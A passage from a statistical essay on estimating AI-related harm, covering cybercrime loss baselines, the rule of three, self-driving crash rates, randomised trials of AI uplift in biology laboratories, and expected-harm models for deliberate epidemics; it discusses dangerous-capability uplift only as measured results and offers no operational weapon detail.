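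The simplest way to estimate worldwide losses is to scale up the $16.6 billion reported to the IC3. A former head of the IC3 said that its complaints represented only 10% to 12% of victims, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, so $16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 gives about $630 billion. But people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, in which case multiplying by ten is too much. If victims reported 90% of losses, which seems extreme, the worldwide total would be about $70 billion. The complaints also leave out what firms spend on repairs and prevention.

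Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and built their own from surveys, which avoid most of the reporting problem by asking a random sample whether they have been victims. For businesses, they used a UK government survey of 2,180 firms. In the past year, 43% had had a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money, and the worst incident cost the affected firms £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 per firm. They tripled this to cover each firm's other incidents, then multiplied by the 1.4 million UK firms with employees, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to go from the UK economy to the world's. The result is about $175 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

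The tripling is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Firms with a breach averaged roughly 20 attacks a year. If only the worst attack cost anything, the world total would be about $60 billion. If all 20 cost the same, it would be about $1.2 trillion.

The estimate for individuals starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 US adults, who had lost an average of $49 a year to six kinds of crime, such as card fraud and goods that never arrived. It adds 25% for inflation, divides by 30% because the six crimes made up about 30% of cybercrimes against individuals, and scales the result to all US adults and then to the world, which gives about $200 billion. However, the table of inputs puts the six crimes' share at 14% for 2024, while the formula uses the older 30%. With 14%, individual losses come to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion, which is still inside the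 original interval.

The last part is prevention. Market research firms estimate yearly cybersecurity spending at $155 billion to $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues used $200 billion and counted half of it, because some of this spending overlaps with the response costs in the business survey.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as triangulation. The term is a bit generous because each source covers a different part of the total, so the sources can't confirm each other as separate measurements of the same quantity could. The closest thing to a check is the scaled-up FBI figure, but its range of $70 billion to $630 billion is too wide to be much of a test. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) also mentions estimates above $500 billion a year, but these don't corroborate the GovAI total because they cover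 scams and exclude the repair and prevention costs that make up much of it.

Still, the survey-based estimate is much better than some of the alternatives. A 2018 study by the RAND Corporation produced three totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The largest is about 22% of world GDP. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that two of RAND's models add up what attackers could destroy without accounting for how likely they are to try, and one of these models counts cornfields as exposed to hackers. The third model assumes that every firm in a sector loses the same share of revenue as the firms whose losses were large enough to be recorded in a database.

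The choice of baseline changes how dangerous a given uplift looks. With a baseline of $500 billion, AI would have to increase cybercrime by only 20% to add $100 billion a year, roughly the level that some companies' policies have treated as catastrophic. With baselines of $100 billion and $1 trillion, the ends of the interval, the required increases would be 100% and 10%. Someone who used the FBI's $16.6 billion as the baseline would conclude that cybercrime had to rise sevenfold.

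A 20% increase is harder to detect. The FBI's total for reported losses in 2025 was $20.877 billion, according to an IC3 brochure, up nearly 26% on the year before. AI could have caused that rise, but so could an increase in the share of losses that victims report, from 10% to 12.6%, with no increase in crime. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that the true US loss in 2025 was $148.2 billion, up 25.8% on the year before, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate builds on the FBI's data and rose by the same percentage as the FBI's total, so the group apparently multiplied both years' totals by about seven. This corrects for under-reporting but provides no separate evidence that losses grew.

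The FBI has also started to count complaints that involve AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 such complaints for 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or 4% of the total. These figures could understate AI's effect, because many victims can't tell that a scammer used AI, or overstate it, because many of the same scammers would have succeeded without it. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware and changes in whom scam operations hire.

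### Events that have hardly ever happened

When there are no events to count, statisticians can still set an upper limit on the risk with the rule of three, the same 3/n limit used for tests without a failure. If a catastrophe has probability p each year, and years are independent, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

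World history offers far fewer trials than a laboratory, which can repeat a test thousands of times. Eighty years without a certain kind of attack rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above 3.7%. If such attacks came every 30 years on average, there would still be a 7% chance of eighty quiet years, so the record doesn't quite exclude that rate. It can hardly distinguish an attack every thousand years from one every million years, because eighty quiet years would be very likely in both cases. It's also doubtful whether all eighty years should count. If the technology for the attack has existed for only twenty years, the bound rises to about 14%.

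Analysts sometimes use the bound as if it were the best estimate, which exaggerates the risk. When no events have occurred, any best estimate depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials before dividing, gives 1.2% a year after eighty years without an event. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives about half that.

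An alternative is to extrapolate from a reference class, a set of similar past events. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a 2026 study of AI and the US power grid, in which a catastrophic attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

Suppose an attack as big as the largest on record happens once every ten years. If attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the yearly probability of the catastrophic attack is 1 in 100,000. If they become only about three times rarer, it is 1 in 1,000. We can't tell from the record which rate is right, because all known attacks are at the small end of the range. The extrapolation also assumes that large attacks differ from small ones only in size, but they may need skills or motives that today's attackers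 lack.

Researchers can also ask experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated its baselines from threat intelligence, past cases and one expert's review of each model. To estimate the effect of AI on one scenario, it used a Delphi study, in which nine experts gave figures, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then gave new figures. The estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than for probabilities, and any baseline for expected harm needs those same quantities.

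The team also had language models play the experts. The models' answers varied less than the human experts' answers and, for quantities, were often lower, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Experts get better at estimating when they learn how their estimates turned out, and nobody gets this feedback about events that happen less than once in a lifetime. Forecasts of epidemic risk have the same weakness. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises readers not to base decisions on its exact numbers yet, but defends publishing them because other experts can then see which input they disagree with. That seems right to me, because elicitation is useful for finding where experts disagree but poor at resolving the disagreement.

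There is even less evidence for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for them and concluded that the available data couldn't support one. The control group in a laboratory trial can show how often novices complete a task without AI, but not how many people would try to build a weapon. For events like these, researchers could have good evidence that AI doubles the risk and still not know the expected number of deaths to within a factor of a hundred.

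### When almost everyone uses AI

All these baselines become harder to estimate as AI spreads. In the survey by Parikh and colleagues, 57% of US adults had already used generative AI for a personal purpose. If that figure reaches 95%, the remaining 5% will probably include many people who are very old, very poor or opposed to AI on principle, and their health will differ from other people's for those reasons. AI will also have changed their news, jobs and friends, even though they don't use it themselves.

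One solution is to use historical controls, people from before the exposure existed. This is easy for suicide at the moment because the latest estimates, according to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* page, end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and a comparison with it would attribute to AI everything else that has changed since. Old data can also become outdated quickly. The six cybercrimes in the 2020 survey fell from 30% to 14% of cybercrimes against individuals in about five years, as cryptocurrency and romance scams grew.

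More recent data can overstate the baseline because they already include some of AI's effect. Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion as a "no-AI" baseline, but it draws on a 2025 business survey and 2024 security spending. If AI had already raised the total by 10%, the true baseline would be about $455 billion.

Companies can instead keep an older AI model and test the new one against it. This comparison will remain possible however many people use AI, but it measures only the difference between the two models. Researchers can also use risk models to estimate the harm without AI, as the cyber risk models do when they assume attackers who make little or no use of it. They can keep making such estimates indefinitely, but the assumptions will become harder to check as the time before AI grows more distant.

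### Self-driving cars against human drivers

The crash rate of self-driving cars is the best existing example of a population measure for AI harm. Miles driven are a natural unit of exposure, US regulators require companies to report crashes, and human drivers on the same streets in the same years provide a comparison.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars to a benchmark for human drivers. The cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for the human benchmark. The relative risk is therefore 0.15, an 85% reduction (two later papers cite the study's reduction as 80%), and the cars avoid one injury crash for about every 420,000 miles. But this estimate is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 20 expected at the human rate. Accounting only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere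 from 56% to 97%.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. Its human benchmarks come from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven. Human Progress's summary of the results lists 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

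The main difficulty is that many human drivers don't call the police after a minor crash, while a self-driving car company has to report minor crashes too. A raw comparison therefore makes the AI look worse than it is. Researchers correct for this by raising the human benchmark. If police record only two thirds of human injury crashes, for example, a recorded rate of 2.0 per million miles becomes 3.0. The earlier Waymo study also adjusted for vehicle and road type, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

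An error in this correction matters more when the effect is smaller. If the benchmark were 50% too high, a reported reduction of 85% would really be 78%, which hardly changes the conclusion. But a reported reduction of 55%, the figure for police-reported crashes in the 7.14-million-mile study, would shrink to about 33%. Few of the suspected effects of chatbots are likely to be as large as 85%.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares autonomous vehicles with a mismatched human baseline. It divides incidents from a public database by autonomous miles and gets 1.67 per million, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The autonomous rate looks only 20% lower, but the database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and the incidents come from several places while the miles come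 only from California. The paper itself urges caution about the comparison.

Location can distort the benchmark too. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that counting miles isn't enough, because the result also depends on how researchers build the benchmark and on geography and driving conditions. A car that works only in sunny cities would look safe beside a state average that includes icy mountain roads. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported in July on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, close to Waymo's own results. But the reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap.

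Two other methods avoid some of these problems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it doesn't require mileage data. This can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share for driverless cars, but not whether the cars crash less often. The other method uses insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, many of which can brake or steer by themselves. The newest-car baseline will keep changing as human drivers get more automated help, but so far the two comparisons give similar results.

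Deaths are so rare that even self-driving cars have driven too few miles for a precise estimate of their death rate. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. If there had been no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 1.8 per 100 million miles. The US road death rate is a little over 1 per 100 million miles, so even a perfect record would not yet show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

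## Measuring the effect of AI access in randomised trials

A baseline shows how much harm to expect without AI. To find out how much AI adds, researchers need two groups that differ only in their access to it. People who choose to use AI may be younger, lonelier or more skilled than those who don't, so comparing users with non-users in everyday life can't isolate its effect. A randomised trial avoids this problem because researchers assign access to AI by chance.

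Random assignment gives both groups, on average, the same mix of talent, patience, age and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Any difference in results then comes from either AI access or luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. In a single trial, the groups can still differ by chance. If 6% of people would succeed at a task whatever help they had, the success rate in a random group of 76 would typically differ from 6% by two or three percentage points.

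Trials measure the effect of being offered AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it. To keep the groups comparable, researchers have to count each participant in their randomly assigned group, including those who drop out or never open the chatbot.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks, they worked alone for four hours a day with low-risk materials on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no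 instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

The lottery assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the lottery. Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who graded their samples did not, because two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together.

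The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI access completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

We can treat completing this workflow as the outcome and calculate the usual measures, because completion, though harmless in itself, is a proxy for a step towards harm. The relative risk is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval −8.8 to +6.1), which would mean one fewer completion for every 72 people given AI.

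Converting that interval into an NNH gives two ranges that meet at infinity. At +6.1 points, one extra person completes the workflow for every 16 given AI. As the difference shrinks, the NNH grows, reaching 100 at one point, 1,000 at a tenth of a point and infinity at zero, where AI has no effect. Below zero, AI prevents completions, and the figure becomes a "number needed to benefit" (the benefit is to the public), which falls from infinity to 11 at −8.8 points. The result is therefore compatible with one extra completion per 16 people given AI, with no effect, and with one fewer completion per 11 people.

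Inverting the risk difference and the two ends of its confidence interval gives an NNH of −72 with a range from −11 to 16. That range excludes −72 and includes an NNH of 5, which corresponds to a risk difference outside the confidence interval. When the interval for the risk difference contains zero, reporting the risk difference is much clearer.

Chance strongly affects the estimate when so few people succeed. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the estimate would have changed from one fewer completion per 72 people to one more per 82. The individual tasks provide more information because more people succeeded at most of them. The table uses Active Site's success rates, and its intervals are approximate.

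| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | People given AI per extra success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4 (−9 to +17) | 24 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 (−2 to +29) | 7 |
| Molecular cloning (assembling DNA) | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to +9) | One fewer success per 35 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6 (−5 to +18) | 16 |
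| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +4 (−5 to +13) | 26 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−8.8 to +6.1) | One fewer completion per 72 |

The effect is clearest for cell culture, with one extra success for about every 7 people given AI access. But the interval is wide, running from a number needed to harm (NNH) of about 3.5 through infinity (no effect) to a number needed to benefit of 60. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. The interval for that difference excludes zero, giving an NNH between about 3 and 56. However, people decided whether to keep attending after they were randomly assigned, so if AI affected who stayed, the remaining groups no longer match.

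Analysts can't estimate the success rate for a whole attack by multiplying the rates for its steps. In the table's internet group, multiplying the rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. Capable people tended to succeed at more than one task, and nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. A risk model that treated the tasks as independent would underestimate the completion rate by a factor of more than five.

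Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by dividing the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, but these results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks gave a relative risk of 1.32 for the core workflow, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. With a baseline of 6.6%, this would mean about one extra completion for every 50 people. The estimate is positive even though the observed result was slightly negative, because the model also uses data from tasks on which the AI group did better. The team added this analysis because few people completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered analysis.

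The result surprised many experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of it from 77 superforecasters and specialists, some of whom later lowered their estimates of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic. The forecasts were that 12% of novices would finish the core workflow without AI and 27% with it. The predicted risk difference of 15 points is well above the trial's interval, which has an upper limit of 6.1 points, but the predicted relative risk of 2.25 is inside the trial's interval for that measure. The trial therefore shows that AI did not help an extra 15 in every 100 novices to finish in eight weeks, but AI may still have doubled their chances of finishing.

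### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a trial that compares two proportions, p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The difference between the groups is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

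Active Site designed its trial to detect a large effect. The team assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting this difference. The tasks were harder than expected, and only 6.6% completed them without AI. Detecting a doubling of that rate would require about 320 people per group, over four times as many as took part, and detecting an increase of 2 percentage points would require about 2,750. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

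A trial needs far fewer people to detect the same relative effect on an easier task. If AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4, the trial needs about 70 people per group when the baseline rate is 55%, as it was for cell culture, and about 1,600 when it is 6.6%. This is a good reason to measure intermediate steps as well as the full workflow, but growing cells is much further from building a weapon than completing the workflow is.

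Large trials aren't necessarily too expensive to run. In a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million and the costs of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so quadrupling the number of participants should cost less than four times as much. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, since this one took four people more than a year.

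### Larger effects on a computer

AI seems to help novices much more when all the work happens on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of difficult biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices answered a little over 17% of questions correctly with AI and about 5% with only the internet. The difference of 12 percentage points means one extra correct answer for about every 8 questions. Because this figure counts questions rather than novices, it doesn't mean that one novice in eight gained a dangerous skill.

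Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But an increase from 5% to 17% is only about 3.4-fold. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the paper labels its interval as an odds ratio interval. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. It is close to the relative risk when the outcome is rare, but much further from 1 than the relative risk when the outcome is common. With a baseline of 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a success rate of 81% and a relative risk of only 1.6.

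The size of the effect varied widely between tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with AI, above the 22.2% that experts scored without it. On a DNA fragment design task, novices' scores rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. On a long virology task, however, novices scored slightly lower with AI (53.4%) than without it (58.2%). Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, so there was less for AI to find. On most of the tests, the best models working alone did better than novices who used AI.

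Only part of this study was randomised. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds were randomly assigned to a condition, but the 10 who answered the written questions alternated between working with AI and without it. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of differences between people, but participants could carry what they learned from AI into the next task without it, which would make the measured effect too small.

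Both studies used models from mid-2025, several of them the same, so differences between models probably don't explain the gap in results. Transcripts from Active Site's trial suggest some reasons. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, also calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

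Active Site's result is not good evidence about today's models. Claude Mythos 5.1 was released more than a year after the trial began. Anthropic judges, without reporting a risk difference, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but that it cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

### Grading plans, and turning scores into cases

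Researchers can't let anyone carry out an attack, so in many trials participants write a plan and experts grade it. In an early trial, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a 2023 AI model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study of an Amazon model before its release. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had 527 usable entries from non-experts. One group planned without the model, a second planned with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

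The team called an effect material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, equalled at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the effect on radiological plans met all three criteria. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

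This study has two weaknesses as a test of cause and effect. Gupta and colleagues describe balancing the groups by earlier experience with AI but do not mention random assignment, so the groups could have differed in other ways. The revision comparison also lacks a control group that spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from having another day to think.

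The 10% rule is less strict than it may sound because some of the ratings are probabilities, such as the chance that a plan would succeed, and a rise of 10% of the scale then means 10 percentage points. If we take these ratings at face value, an effect is material under the rule only if it causes at least one extra success per 10 attempts. A model that raised the chance of success from 2% to 8% would quadruple it but would not meet the threshold.

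Experts rated the chance of delivering the weapon at 23% for radiological plans written with the model, and between 7% and 11% for the other types. These figures cover only the plans written with AI, so they are not risk differences. They are also opinions about untested plans. An expert who consistently overestimates how easy attacks are would inflate the ratings in both groups, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than the ratings themselves.

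A difference in average scores cannot be inverted to give a number needed to harm (NNH), because an NNH is based on counts of cases. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in April 2026, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference of 0.27 is a gain in marks. To calculate an NNH, evaluators would first have to decide which scores count as a case.

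This decision matters a lot in trials of persuasion, because opinions usually shift by degrees. Suppose people in a trial rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 after talking with either a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. Ratings in the control group follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The persuasive chatbot shifts the whole curve up by 5 points.

| What counts as a case | Neutral chatbot | Persuasive chatbot | Relative risk | NNH |
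| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support above 50 | 50% | 59.9% | 1.2 | 10 |
| Support above 70 | 15.9% | 22.7% | 1.4 | 15 |
| Support above 90 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.8 | 58 |

All three rows describe the same data. A campaigner who wants to make the chatbot sound dangerous could quote the NNH of 10 or the relative risk of 1.8. Researchers should choose the cut-off before they see the results and have a reason for it, such as the level of support at which people actually vote for the policy. If they have no such reason, the average shift of 5 points is the better figure to report.

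An NNH also reflects only the net effect, so it doesn't show whether AI affected people in opposite directions. If a chatbot persuades 15 people in 100 and dissuades another 5, the trial shows a net effect of 10 in 100 and an NNH of 10. In Active Site's cloning task, good advice from the models may have helped some participants succeed while wrong advice made others fail. A trial can't separate the two groups, because nobody knows how each participant would have done under the other condition.

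### What can distort the result

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running human uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial with two groups of 55 can reliably detect an increase from 50% to 75%, but not a much smaller one, so statistical power is a problem for many trials besides Active Site's. The interviews mainly covered other problems that a larger sample would not solve.

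A trial may not measure what people want to know. Researchers have to choose one route to an attack, and a finding of no uplift on that route is little evidence about the others. Success on a simplified task also may not lead to success in reality. Active Site, for example, supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask participants to put the steps together from beginning to end.

Control groups are also becoming harder to set up. In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't get the drug, but almost anyone can open a chatbot at home. Such contamination makes effects look smaller. If AI raises success by 15 percentage points and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the measured difference falls to 12 points. Active Site used locked-down laptops and kept the groups in separate rooms, and only 4 of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to occasional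 AI use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Longer and more realistic studies, in which people work at home, have less protection against contamination.

AI models can change during a trial, which rarely happens with a drug. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests, apparently after an unannounced update. In Active Site's trial, participants with AI gained access to GPT-5 about six weeks after the start. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, because everyone in the AI group got the new model at the same time. But the result reflects access to a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them.

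Participants also know whether they have AI, and there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People who expect AI to help may try harder or give up later. Hiding group assignments from the graders, as Active Site did, prevents biased grading but doesn't change how participants behave. Real users have expectations too, so a trial meant to predict what they will do should arguably include the effect of expectations, but a trial meant to isolate what the model contributes should not.

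A result that is correct for a trial's participants may not apply to people who would use AI to cause harm. Researchers cannot recruit real terrorists, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives and may give up sooner. Skill with AI also varies and improves over time. One practitioner expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of practice. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of their experiments could have helped the models spot mistakes. But participants who used AI more did not clearly do better at cell culture, so low use may not explain the small effect.

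Practitioners did not expect three of the 16 studies to be published, because of security or commercial concerns. Others appear only as a few lines in a system card, which may omit whether participants had a day or a week. If companies are less likely to publish alarming results, the public evidence will make AI look safer than it is. Reporting checklists would help fill in the missing details, but they would not get unpublished studies released.

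Contamination, inexperienced users and outdated models make the measured effect too small for today's risk, while removing the safety filters and supplying a laboratory probably make it too large. Righetti says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects in biology. The confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't include this uncertainty.

### Whether to test for an effect or describe it

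Some researchers doubt that larger trials are the right goal. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with 10 employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All 10 had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT. The three-day task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a human protein.

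On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all the stages, compared with one of the five without it. Taken literally, this is a risk difference of 40 percentage points and an NNH of 2.5. But if ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had completed all the stages. The team also tested for the protein itself and found it in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without, which raised the NNH to 5. Staff helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

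Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what participants do, which mistakes they make and how they respond to bad advice. In an early version of the study, for example, ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This observation, which a risk difference would not have revealed, suggests a possible safeguard in which models refuse to give novices instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

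Righetti wants large randomised trials about twice a year. Companies would keep running benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. He doubts that a trial for every new model is feasible, since four frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, but he would like trials to become more frequent over time. He accepts that this plan works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after a release. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the company can't tighten the safeguards on those copies in response to a worrying result six months later.

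Hypothesis tests are most open to criticism when they give only a yes or a no. "No significant difference" is a poor summary of Active Site's result because readers may take it to mean that AI doesn't help. A confidence interval avoids this problem and is useful even when it includes zero. Active Site's interval includes zero but excludes the 15-point effect that experts had expected. Variation between people is also a reason to recruit more participants, since random assignment reliably balances groups only when they are large.

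Descriptive studies also need large samples. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that if a dedicated attacker would have a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, a study might need about 100 people with AI to observe the kind of success that happens about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing such a success at least once. By the rule of three, a 95% chance requires about 300 people. Researchers would also need a control group of similar size to tell whether AI had caused the success.

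Both sides support large studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a group of organisations could run them, and would use them to find out where AI helps and then build benchmarks around those points. A trial that records every step can show where AI helps and also estimate the risk difference, as Active Site's did. A population measure requires the risk difference, because detail about how novices use AI doesn't show how many more of them succeed.

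Neither approach will work for rare harms among ordinary users. To detect a doubling of first psychotic episodes from 20 to 40 per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need to follow about 118,000 people in each group for a year, and it would be hard to keep half of them away from chatbots. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests using product releases, because companies often give a new feature to some users before others. If the order doesn't depend on who the users are, researchers can compare the two groups almost as if they had been randomly assigned.

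## Turning uplift into a population's risk of a rare attack

A trial like Active Site's measures how many novices can do part of the laboratory work, with and without AI. To estimate the world's yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic from that result, analysts need several more numbers, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how many of them would evade the police. They combine these numbers, many of which are judgements, in a risk model.

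### The expected-harm model

Most models of deliberate attacks use some version of this formula:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year (N) × probability of success (P) × harm per success (H)

Analysts calculate it once without AI and once with AI, and subtract:

Extra harm = (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

N is the number of people who would try, multiplied by how often each of them tries. P is the share of those people who can do the technical work, multiplied by the chance that the rest of the plan then succeeds. Each probability has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, or the product can be far too low, as it was for Active Site's three core tasks.

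Attackers can complete some steps by more than one route. If an attacker has two independent routes and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A model that includes only one route would underestimate the risk by about half. Anterola and colleagues allow for alternative routes at two of the six stages in their model of biological attacks.

In a hypothetical example, ten people a year try to start an epidemic with a dangerous virus. Nine are novices and one is a trained biologist. AI makes the novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and doesn't help the biologist.

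| | Nine novices | One biologist | All ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that each can make the virus, without AI | 1% | 20% | |
| Chance that each can make the virus, with AI | 5% | 20% | |
| Chance that the rest of the plan then works | 1% | 1% | |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, without AI | 0.09% | 0.20% | 0.29% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.65% |

The fivefold uplift multiplies the total risk of an attack by only 2.2. If laboratory accidents add another 0.5% a year with or without AI, the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic rises from 0.79% to 1.15%, a relative risk of 1.5. The risk difference is 0.36 percentage points whether or not accidents are counted, or one extra epidemic every 278 years on average. If an epidemic kills a million people on average, that is 3,600 extra expected deaths a year.

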